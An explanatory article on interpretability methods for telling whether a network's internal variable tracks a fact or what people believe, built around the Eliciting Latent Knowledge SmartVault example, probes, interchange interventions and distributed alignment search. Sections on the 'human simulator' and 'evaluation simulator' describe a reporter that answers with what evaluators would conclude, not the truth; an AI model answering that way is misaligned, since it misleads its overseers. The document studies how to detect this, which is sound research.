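# Identifying what an internal variable represents by the predictions it controls

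## Why is it hard to tell a model's variable for a fact from its variable for what people believe?

Deciding what a neural network's internal variable represents is an open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of such variables and the computations that use them. It is especially hard when a model predicts both physical events and people's opinions about those events, because the two usually agree. For example, a variable for whether a door is open and a variable for whether people believe it is open will usually change together, so a researcher who finds one can easily mistake it for the other. One way to tell which variable they have found is to change it inside the model and see which predictions change.

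### The vault and the fake image

The standard example is the SmartVault, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond, and an AI system operates the actuators. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose outcome looks good to them. But some plans end with the diamond gone while the camera still shows it, because a thief has put a fake image in front of the lens. The predicted footage is then accurate, but the people who approve of it wrongly believe the diamond is still there.

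Suppose a researcher finds a variable inside the predictor that is high when the diamond sits on its pedestal and low when the pedestal is plainly empty. The variable may track whether the diamond is there, or it may just as well track whether a person will think it is. To see why the difference matters, suppose the original scenario also includes a scale under the pedestal and a guard who watches the footage and says what has happened. The predictor's forecast of the scale's reading is a physical prediction, an output about what will happen in the world. Its forecast of the guard's words is a report prediction, an output about what a person will believe or say.

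| Situation | Scale reading | Guard's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera clear | the diamond's weight | "It's there" |
| Diamond stolen, camera clear | zero | "It's gone" |
| Diamond stolen, fake image before the camera | zero | "It's there" |

The two readings of the variable differ only when the diamond has been stolen and a fake image hides the theft. An input like this, where the physical facts differ from a person's report, is a divergence case.

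The scale is there for a reason. A predictor that learns from footage alone has to work out that a thief will tamper with the camera, or it could not forecast what the camera shows. But once a perfect fake covers the lens for good, such a predictor gains little by keeping track of the diamond behind it. A predictor that must also forecast the scale does gain by it. (A clever thief could rig the scale too. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but decline to rely on them, since a sufficiently capable planner might defeat them all. Here the scale only gives the fact something to control that the guard's opinion does not.)

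### What a probe reads

Looking for such a variable requires some picture of where it could be. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what it received, so that, writing h for the list and ℓ for the layer,

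h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + the update from layer ℓ.

A layer's activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions.

A single entry, or neuron, is often a poor candidate for a variable because individual neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of weights φ over all the entries, and the projection φ·h (multiply entry by entry, then add up) measures how far an activation h lies along it. The conjecture that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the survey by Barez and colleagues, finds support for the weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, and a good deal of evidence against the claim that all of them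 do. When one direction isn't enough to represent a variable, a subspace may be. A subspace is a set of directions in a layer's activations, possibly spread over many neurons. The candidate variable is whatever part of the internal state a researcher is testing for what it represents.

The usual tool for finding such a variable is a linear probe, a small classifier trained separately from the model. The researcher runs the model on many inputs with known labels, records the activation h at some layer, and fits weights w so that w·h is near 1 for "diamond there" and near 0 for "diamond gone". The probe receives only the activation, not the input, so if it succeeds, the activation must carry the information. Probes of this kind have recovered grammatical features of sentences and the state of the board in Othello.

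In the vault, however, success settles very little. Let Z be 1 when the diamond is there and 0 when it is not, and let B be 1 when the guard would think it is there. Suppose that the model holds both, along separate directions u and v, so that the relevant part of the activation is Zu + Bv. The probe then computes

w·h = Z(w·u) + B(w·v).

On ordinary inputs Z equals B, so the output is Z multiplied by (w·u + w·v), and any weights for which that sum is 1 fit the data perfectly. The probe may be reading the fact, the guard's view, or any blend of the two, and the labels contain nothing that would settle the proportions. On a divergence case, with Z = 0 and B = 1, the output is w·v, which training left free. The common practice of preferring small weights does fix a value, but an irrelevant one. If u and v stand at right angles, the smallest weights that fit give

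w·v = |v|² / (|u|² + |v|²),

so the probe leans towards whichever variable happens to have the larger magnitude in the activation.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that training a truth probe requires settled, unambiguous claims, and that on such claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. They had already found one such coincidence in an early probe by Azaria and Mitchell, whose training sentences contained no negations. When negated sentences were added to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Developers can easily add negations to a dataset once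 they notice the gap, but separating "true" from "what people think is true" is harder because people write the labels. Developers can push w·v towards zero by staging fake images and labelling them correctly, but only for tricks that at least one of them understands.

Even with better labels, a probe may correctly read a variable that does nothing in the model. The 2026 paper *Attention Deficits in Language Models* gives a stark example.

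When a model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The paper calls such information "present but not used".

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features aligned with a truth probe differ from those that affect a model's answers. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, using prompts that told it to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many separate features, they ranked 16,384 features by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in the feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. When the team deleted features from both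 lists, removing 16 flipped 13% of answers and removing 54 flipped 27%. Deleting equally large sets of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%.

Part of that gap is to be expected, because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. When the team chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The results still support the narrower point that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as deleting the shared ones, but it changed fewer of the model's answers.

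### Two ways to answer the same question

Developers could train the system to answer questions instead of reading a variable off the predictor. Christiano and colleagues add an extra part to the predictor, called a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and outputs an answer. Developers train the reporter on situations simple enough that people are confident about what happened, and hope it still answers correctly in situations people cannot follow.

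Christiano and colleagues explore what might go wrong by imagining that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The two graphs can differ. The predictor might have one variable for each position in the room, whose value is whatever occupies that position, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is. A reporter could learn to convert the predictor's variables into the human's by searching the positions for the diamond and setting the human's variable to match. This reporter, called the direct translator, answers with what the predictor represents as true.

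Another reporter, the human simulator, would extract only the footage and the actions from the predictor's graph and answer with what a person would conclude from them. When a fake image covers the lens, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

On the training questions, where people are always right, the two reporters give identical answers and so have identical loss, the error score that training reduces. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. One natural remedy is to have someone operate the vault, stage tampering that would fool a colleague, and supply the labels. A reporter that simulates the colleague then fails, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks every weakness in the camera that the operator could have thought of, still fits the labels. That reporter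 goes wrong only when a plan exploits something no human understands, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets a harmless-looking action corrupt the camera's memory. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalties that might make the human simulator harder to learn than the other reporter, but found counterexamples to the simple ones.

### What feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee

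For several years the argument relied on worked examples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) then proved that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

Their argument depends heavily on their definitions. The environment is a causal diagram, a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and it includes the agent's answer and the reward. An agent is a rule that picks a policy for each way the environment might shift, and it is robustly capable on a set of shifts if it picks the best policy for each one. An answer is honest if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world and what it has observed. An honest answer can still be wrong, as when a football referee trusts a linesman's mistaken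 call. An evaluator rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess.

The proof compares two reward functions, one that rewards the true answer and one that rewards the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both functions favour exactly the same policies there. The proof assumes that the evaluator does make a mistake somewhere outside training, where the functions favour different policies. An agent that maximises agreement with the evaluator everywhere is robustly capable on the training data, so a training strategy that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce it. Friedl and colleagues call this agent the evaluation simulator, which generalises the human simulator to any mechanism that does the grading. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly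 capable agent is the evaluation simulator, at least in the fairly simple environments to which the theorem applies.

The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, and it assumes that training is indifferent between solutions that fit equally well. Real training procedures are not indifferent. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower its loss, tends towards some of these solutions over others, and nobody has shown that it tends towards the simulator. So the theorem limits how certain developers can be of getting an honest agent, but honest agents could still emerge most of the time. The theorem also makes the developers' task easier by assuming that the agent and the developers share the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Christiano and colleagues worry that a powerful predictor's variables might not match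 ours.

The theorem does, however, show that further evidence has to come from how agents arrive at their answers, since two agents can answer alike throughout training and still get there in different ways. The direct translator's answer depends on the predictor's variable for the diamond, while the human simulator's depends on the forecast footage and a model of human inference. The theorem doesn't cover feedback or tests that use those internal differences, and Friedl and colleagues name feedback from interpretability methods as a direction for future work.

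Behaviour alone can still provide evidence for a different claim, that it is useful to describe a model as having degrees of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models for 16 different judgements or decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they inferred a single number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. With the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, which is decent evidence for the claim about those models. But the inferred number is a summary of outputs and has no location in the network. In a setting where the facts and the evaluator's opinion always agree, it would fit a model that tracks either one.

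### Identifying a variable by what uses it

If correlation cannot separate the two candidates, their effects might. Christiano and colleagues partly develop this idea in an appendix on what it means for a model to "know" something. They list informal signs that a model knows a fact Z, two of which concern the model's internals. The first is that some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and that correlation causes the model's lower loss. The second is that, on the particular input in question, the same feature is the reason the model's output scores better in the actual world than it would if the fact were different.

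In the example of the vault with a scale, these conditions require more than the correlation a probe detects. However well a variable correlates with the diamond, it fails if later layers ignore it, because the forecasts would be no worse without it. A variable passes if it improves the forecast of the scale because it matches the diamond. It also passes on the fake-image input, where a scale forecast based on the guard's opinion would be wrong. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that the conditions are necessary for knowledge, and they say they do not know how to test for them in an arbitrary case. They wanted a way to recognise clear failures, which is easier than defining knowledge.

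Consumer-based theories of content in philosophy develop this idea more fully. The best known is Ruth Millikan's, from the 1980s. On Millikan's account, what a representation means depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. Specifically, it depends on what must be true for the consumer's response to have the effect that natural selection preserved it for. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers only when danger was near, so the splash means danger, even if beavers slap at harmless things most of the time.

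In a network, the consumers are the later computations that turn a variable into an output, and training takes the place of natural selection. The part of the predictor that forecasts the scale works when the variable it uses matches the diamond, while the part that forecasts the guard's words needs a variable that matches the guard's view. Two variables that are perfectly correlated in the data can therefore differ in content, because different consumers use them.

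Herrmann and Levinstein include a similar condition in their account of when an internal representation counts as a belief. They propose four requirements, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to be right. Coherence requires it to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. This requirement is partly for convenience, and they concede that the evidence so far on whether it can be met is somewhat discouraging. Use requires the model to rely on the representation to determine its output, in the way one relies on a belief.

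Testing the use requirement calls for intervention. In one illustration, a model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and picks the umbrella. The researcher then pushes the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now picks the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding the choice. (A related technique, called an interchange intervention, copies a variable's value from one run of the model into another.) Grammar allows a cleaner test, because changing the variable for a noun's number from plural to singular should change "are" to "is". With belief, the right change is harder to predict because the output also depends on what the model is trying to do. Accurate beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two produce opposite statements.

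How a model uses a variable may not be enough to determine what the variable represents. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria for linguistic representations Herrmann and Levinstein compare with their own, requires a representation to be used, to carry information about the property, and to be capable of getting it wrong. The vault example shows why the information requirement is needed. Near the predictor's output, there may be a variable whose only effect is to make the word "there" more likely in the forecast of what the guard will say. Changing this variable always changes the forecast statement, but the variable need not represent the diamond or anyone's belief about it.

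Jerry Fodor raised an older and more fundamental objection to theories like Millikan's. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond have nearly always been flies. The brain state that triggers the snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and the frog's history of successful snaps fits all three. A predictor trained without fake images has the same ambiguity, because the guard's opinion about the diamond was correct every time the predictor made a correct forecast. Millikan answers that only one of the coinciding properties explains why the response helped. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was food, not because it was dark. This answer applies reasonably well to the vault, because the diamond presses on the scale and the guard's opinion does not.

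But it carries over only so far, because the scale responds only to weight. If the thief leaves a stone as heavy as the diamond, the reading stays the same, so a variable that controls the model's prediction of the reading might represent the diamond or just something of that weight on the pedestal. Experiments on that prediction alone can't distinguish the two, but it might help to test whether the variable also controls the model's prediction of what a jeweller would find on examining the pedestal.

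## How does swapping an internal value show which predictions depend on it?

To learn whether a model's prediction about the scale or the guard's words depends on a variable, a researcher changes that variable's value inside the model and compares the predictions before and after. The comparison means little unless the researcher has worked out beforehand which predictions should change. Intuition is a poor guide here, because changing a variable for the diamond should usually change both predictions, even though one might expect it to change only the one about the scale. Researchers can use causal models to specify exactly which predictions should change.

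### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call these rules mechanisms in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The models discussed here have no randomness and no loops through which a variable depends on itself, so the input values determine all the others.

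A neural network fits this definition as it stands. A small one with two hidden layers is the causal model

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, Y the output, and each f the computation of one layer. A few lines of logic about a thief and a guard fit the definition equally well, which is why researchers can compare the two.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. To set H₂ to h, researchers replace "H₂ = f₂(H₁)" with "H₂ = h" and leave f₃ unchanged. Y may then change, while X and H₁ keep their values because they come earlier. Setting a value is different from observing it. If the guard says "It's gone", we learn something about the diamond, but forcing the guard to say so would not remove the diamond. Such experiments are hard to carry out cleanly in an economy or a brain, but Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and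 set every variable in a network exactly.

### Copying a value from one run to another

A researcher could write any number into an activation, but for most numbers no input would ever have produced them, and the response may reveal little about how the network normally works. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, give this as the reason for using interchange interventions, which take the new value from another real run. The procedure needs a base input b, a source input s and a candidate variable C:

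1. Run the model on b and note its ordinary output, N(b).
2. Run the model on s and record the value of the candidate variable, C(s).
3. Run the model on b again, and overwrite C with C(s) when the computation reaches it.
4. Let the later layers continue as usual and read the patched output, N(b; C ← C(s)).

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with an imaginary network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two digits and stores their sum at some location. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the location holds 9 in the source run, and copying that value into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output would instead be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the location stored only the first digit, 15 if it stored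 the complete sum, and 6 if no later layer used it.

A swap is therefore more selective than a probe. The same paper compared the two on BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes detected the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases (such as "odd idea" and "idea") at nearly every location examined, but swaps changed the model's answer in the predicted way at only a few.

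### When a simple model matches a network

One correct patched output could be luck. If a network works like some simple causal model H, then H should correctly predict the result of every swap. When it does, H is a constructive abstraction of the network.

It starts from an alignment, which assigns a group of the network's variables to each variable of H. The groups may not overlap, and the alignment ignores any network variable that belongs to none of them. It also includes a translation from the values in each group to the values of the corresponding variable, for example from four neurons' activations to "true" or "false". Let τ translate a complete state of the network into a state of H, and let ω translate an intervention on the network into one on H. Then H is a constructive abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

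τ(state of N after i) = state of H after ω(i).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. (The definition deals in whole groups of neurons. If a variable is spread over many neurons as a subspace, the researcher first has to rotate the coordinates so that it occupies some of the new ones.)

*Causal Abstraction* uses the example of a network with hand-set weights that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs either both match or both differ. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources when swapping both intermediate variables at once. The paper's code verifies that the network and the algorithm agree in all of these cases.

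Nobody can try every swap on a language model, and trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the simple causal model predicts. If C is the candidate variable and X the variable of H that it supposedly matches, then

IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b; C ← C(s)) = H(b; X ← X(s)).

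A high IIA can be worthless if the swaps were never supposed to change the output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. One hypothesised variable is the position of the repeated name, and another is which name it is. Leaving the network untouched scored 33.3% on the position variable. It scored 100.0% on the name variable, because swapping that variable should not change the answer. An IIA of 99% would therefore be impressive for the position variable but no evidence for the name variable. It helps to report the score for the untouched network and to include what the 2021 paper calls impactful pairs, for which the simple model predicts a changed output.

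A candidate can also score well because it carries too much information. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the addition example by training GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the first four layers, they could swap each number separately. Over the remaining layers, the model gradually combined the numbers, and hypotheses about partial sums matched only some of the swaps. But the hypothesis that the swapped part of the activation determines the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, even where no addition had taken place. The swapped part had 256 dimensions, enough to carry everything about the three numbers that affects the answer, so the perfect score shows only that the swap transferred all of that information.

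### The vault with two predictions

An adding network has one output, but identifying a variable by the predictions it controls requires scoring each swap on at least two predictions. *RAVEL* does this with language models, using questions about the attributes of cities, among other things. Suppose a researcher has a candidate variable for a city's continent and copies its value from a run about Tokyo into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia". If the researcher makes the same swap in a run on "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". Huang and colleagues call the score on the first test Cause and the score on the second Iso, for isolation, and average them. They add that there may be no variable that scores perfectly on both, which would itself be informative about how the model stores its knowledge.

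In the vault, however, the researcher should use the causal model to get the expected value of both predictions for each swap, rather than demand isolation. The guard should notice when someone removes the diamond in plain view, so a score that penalised a candidate for changing the guard's report would reject the variable the researcher is looking for.

Let D be 1 if the diamond is present, T be 1 if a fake image hangs before the camera, and V be 1 if the camera shows a diamond. (D is the fact that the discussion of probes called Z, and V stands in for B, the guard's view, since this guard believes the camera.) Let S be the physical prediction, with 1 for the diamond's weight and 0 for an empty scale, and let R be the report prediction, with 1 for "It's there" and 0 for "It's gone". The causal model is

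V = D or T, S = D, R = V.

The model thus has one path from D to the scale and another from D through V to the guard. The table shows both predictions before and after each swap, with S first and R second. The source run always has the opposite value of the swapped variable.

| Base run | Before | After swapping D | After swapping V |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1, T = 0: diamond present, camera clear | 1, 1 | 0, 0 (both move) | 1, 0 (report only) |
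| D = 0, T = 0: diamond gone, camera clear | 0, 0 | 1, 1 (both move) | 0, 1 (report only) |
| D = 1, T = 1: diamond present, fake image | 1, 1 | 0, 1 (physical only) | 1, 0 (report only) |
| D = 0, T = 1: diamond gone, fake image | 0, 1 | 1, 1 (physical only) | 0, 0 (report only) |

Swapping D always changes the physical prediction (the scale reading). It changes the report only when the camera is clear, because when a fake image is in place, T = 1 keeps V at 1 whatever happens to the diamond. Swapping V always changes the report but never changes the scale reading.

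A variable for the true state of the world normally controls both predictions, because people usually see what is there. Control over the report is therefore not evidence that a variable represents someone's opinion. D differs from a variable for the guard's opinion in that it stops controlling the report when the guard cannot see the diamond.

Swaps of V need more caution than swaps of D. After the swap in the first row, the model holds D = 1 and V = 0, a diamond in front of a clear camera that shows an empty pedestal. No input produces that combination, or any of the combinations created by the other V swaps in the table. An interchange intervention copies a value that the variable takes on some input, but that value may not fit the rest of the base run. The causal model still defines an output for such a state, but the state never arose in a trained network's training, and the network's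 later layers might, for instance, use the intact value of D to override the altered V.

Divergence cases are useful as sources too. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's write-up of its contest for solutions to the vault problem, describes two worlds with identical camera footage. In the first the diamond is safe, and in the second a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. In our notation, the first world has D = 1 and T = 0, the second has D = 0 and T = 1, and both have V = 1. If the first is the base run and the second is the source, copying D changes both predictions to 0, while copying V changes nothing because V is the same in both runs.

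Using a divergence case as the source shows which value the candidate variable takes when fact and appearance differ. Putting a fake image in the base run shows whether the report uses the candidate directly or only through what the camera shows.

### How rare fakes hide the difference

Ordinary runs are enough to tell D from V, because V never affects the scale, but not to tell D from a variable that merges the two. A second predictor might have a single variable M for "diamond there", which feeds both predictions directly, so that S = M and R = M. This predictor cannot represent a theft that the guard fails to notice. But if thieves take the diamond in half of all runs and fake images appear independently in 1%, such a theft happens in about one run in 200. If the predictor is right about everything else, its average accuracy could still be excellent.

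Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs in which the base and source runs differ on whether the diamond is there, and 10 of the base runs have a fake image. In the first predictor, swapping D changes the physical prediction in all 1,000 pairs and the report in 990. In the second, swapping M changes both in all 1,000. The results for a variable that represents the fact and one that merges fact and appearance therefore differ only in how often the report changes, 99% of the time versus 100%.

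IIA makes the difference even smaller. Suppose the researcher tests the first predictor, which has separate variables, against the wrong hypothesis that D is the merged variable M. The hypothesis fails only when the swap removes a diamond from behind a fake image, because the hypothesis then predicts "It's gone" while the network predicts "It's there". When the swap puts a diamond behind the image, both predictions are "It's there". The hypothesis therefore fails on only half of the fake-image pairs and gets an IIA of 99.5%.

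Noise in real experiments hides gaps this small. When Muratore and Mathis repeated one of their training runs three times, the IIA varied by about 0.9 points either way. A small sample may also contain no relevant pair. With 100 randomly chosen base runs, the chance that none has a fake image is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The remedy is to choose the base runs deliberately. If half of them have a fake image, swapping D moves the report in 50% of pairs and swapping M still moves it in 100%. If all of them have a fake image, the figures are 0% and 100%, even though the networks are the same. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that an interchange score is an average over particular distributions of inputs and interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. In one of Asiaee's examples, each swap replaces a random selection of a simple model's variables.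 Replacing each variable with probability 0.1 tests agreement under mild disturbance, while a probability of 0.5 makes the test far more severe. Similarly, the claim that D and M behave alike is nearly true for ordinary days at the vault but false for days when a thief fakes the image.

Researchers often keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that they don't confuse a failure of the interpretation with a failure of the model. This is sensible, but it can make the problem worse. Applied to the second predictor, this filter would remove every run in which a fake image conceals a theft, because the predictor gets those runs wrong. It would keep runs with a fake image and the diamond still in place. These are easy to overlook because the guard is right, but they work well as base runs. Swapping the diamond out should change only the scale prediction in the first predictor, but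 both predictions in the second.

A confusion much like that of D with V has occurred in a real network. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is true or false. The model was right on 99.7% of test inputs. The researchers then searched for the location of the final answer and found an early candidate with an IIA of about 0.78, clearly better than chance but far from perfect. To find out where it failed, they linked two inputs whenever swaps in both directions gave the predicted output, then looked for large groups of inputs in which nearly every pair was linked.

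In the main group, "o₁ and o₂" was almost always false. The formula then reduces to o₃, so a variable that tracks only o₃ can be mistaken for the final answer. The formula has the same form as V = D or T, with o₃ in place of D and "o₁ and o₂" in place of T. Similarly, when the camera is clear, a variable for the diamond can be mistaken for a variable for what the camera shows.

Li and colleagues could see the problem because "o₁ and o₂" was true in a quarter of their inputs, which kept the score well below 1. Their grouping method would probably miss fake images that occur only 1% of the time. They accept a group if at least 98% of its possible links are present. Under the wrong hypothesis that D is the merged variable, about 99% of all pairs in the vault example would be linked, so they would accept the entire set of inputs as one well-explained group. The method is good at finding common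 exceptions, but for exceptions as rare as a skilled theft, a researcher has to suspect them in advance and score the runs with T = 0 and T = 1 separately.

### The four possible outcomes

With two predictions, a swap can move the physical one only, the report only, both or neither.

If only the physical prediction changes, the model's forecast of the scale depends on the candidate variable in that base run, and its forecast of the guard's words does not. This is the expected result for D behind a fake image, and it is strong evidence that the variable does not represent the guard's view. The variable could still represent the diamond, its weight, or just the number the model is about to forecast. The result would be surprising with a clear camera. It might mean that the predicted report depends on another copy of the fact, or that the researcher made the swap too late in the network, after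 the model had already used the variable to predict the report.

If the swap changes only the predicted report, the candidate is probably not what the model uses to forecast the scale. It could still represent a physical fact rather than someone's belief. T, for example, represents whether a fake image hangs in front of the lens. When the diamond is gone, swapping T changes the predicted report but not the predicted scale reading, because scales do not respond to pictures. A second physical prediction, such as what a technician would find on inspecting the lens, would help to distinguish T from V. Without one, a candidate that changes only the report could represent the fake image, the camera's picture, the guard's belief or the guard's choice of words.

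If both predictions move, the interpretation depends on the base run. If the camera was clear, the result fits D and M equally well, but it also fits a swap that copied too much. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test in which a swap should change a city's country in the model while preserving its continent and language. Copying the entire activation failed to isolate the country, but copying a learned subspace did well in the middle layers. If the base run used a fake image, changing D alone should not change the report, so the candidate probably includes something besides D. Neither result shows the route by which the variable affects the report. Finding that route requires a further test that holds V fixed while D changes.

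If neither prediction changes, the model may not be using the variable, but there are other possible explanations. The variable may have had the same value in the source run as in the base run, as V does in ARC's pair of worlds. Another variable may determine the output in that base run. When the diamond is present, for example, swapping T changes nothing because V is 1 either way. The network may hold a second copy of the variable that the swap didn't change. Or the swap may have made one answer less likely without making another the most likely, which a score based on the top answer wouldn't detect. The benchmark therefore measures the gap between the model's scores for the two names when it tests the GPT-2 variable on which doing nothing scores 100%. Before concluding that a variable is unused, a researcher should at least try base runs in which the causal model predicts a change.

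## How is a variable found when it is spread over many neurons?

To copy a candidate variable from one run to another, a researcher has to know where it is. Later layers use weighted sums of an activation's entries, and a variable can contribute to those sums equally well through one entry or a mixture of thousands. The simplest guess, that the variable is in a particular group of neurons, may therefore be wrong.

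In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, which it learned to do perfectly. They looked for neurons that held two intermediate facts: whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches. The best groups of neurons had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.60 to 0.73, when guessing would give about 0.50. Swapping the values along a learned set of directions in the same layer raised the IIA to 1.00.

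### Learning the directions

They found those directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent. For an activation with n entries, let Q be an n × n orthogonal matrix, meaning its columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. (Geiger and colleagues write R, but that letter already stands for the report prediction.) Multiplying an activation by Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, gives its coordinates along those columns. DAS rotates the base and source activations, h_b and h_s, into Qᵀh_b and Qᵀh_s, overwrites the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back with Q.

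If P holds the first k columns of Q, the patched activation is

h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Pᵀ(h_s − h_b) is the difference between the two runs along the k directions, and multiplying by P converts that difference into a change in the full activation. The part of the activation perpendicular to the k directions keeps its value from the base run. If k equals n, PPᵀ is the identity matrix and the formula gives whole-state patching, h′ = h_s.

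The directions start out random. For each training pair, the simple causal model H supplies the output that the swap should produce, y* = H(b; X ← X(s)). The loss is

L(P) = average over pairs (b, s) of −log p(y* | b, h′),

where p(y* | b, h′) is the probability that the patched network gives to y*. Gradient descent adjusts P to lower this loss. The network's weights stay frozen, and so does the causal model, so training changes only which part of the activation the swap copies.

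The researcher still has to choose the layer, the token position and k. With activations of 4,096 entries, Huang and colleagues tried k = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 and picked the value that did best on separate development data. They also learned only the k columns of P, since the swap doesn't use the rest of Q. This makes DAS fairly quick to train. At k = 128, training on 1,000 pairs took about 50 seconds on one graphics processor.

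DAS identifies a subspace, but the individual columns of P have no meaning of their own, because rotating them among themselves leaves PPᵀ unchanged.

### One swap by hand

Suppose that a layer of the vault's predictor has just two neurons, and that its activation is

h = D(0.8, 0.6) + T(−0.6, 0.8),

with D for the diamond and T for the fake image, as before. Each variable has its own direction, but both neurons mix the two. Later layers compute a scale score, 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂, which works out to D, and a report score, 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which works out to D + T. Each prediction is 1 if its score is above 0.5. The network therefore predicts the scale from D and the guard's words from "D or T", as in the causal model.

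Let the base run have the diamond behind a fake image, so h_b = (0.2, 1.4). Let the source run have no diamond and a clear camera, so h_s = (0, 0). Copying D should change the scale prediction to 0 and leave the report at 1. With P = (0.8, 0.6) as a single column,

Pᵀ(h_s − h_b) = 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × (−1.4) = −1,

h′ = (0.2, 1.4) − (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8).

| What the swap copies | Patched activation | Scale score | Report score | Predictions (scale, report) |
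|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1, 1 |
| neuron 1 | (0, 1.4) | 0.84 | 1.96 | 1, 1 |
| neuron 2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0, 0 |
| both neurons | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0, 0 |
| the direction (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0, 1 |

Only the last swap gives the right pair of predictions. A researcher who swapped only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that the layer has no separate variable for the diamond.

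### Checking a learned subspace

DAS picks the directions that score best on its training pairs, so its score on those pairs overstates how well it would do on new ones. The perfect score on the matching task comes from training pairs. A fair test uses held-out pairs, and it matters what the researcher holds out. Huang and colleagues use two splits in RAVEL. One tests on cities that were not in the training data, using prompts that were, and the other tests on new prompts about cities from the training data.

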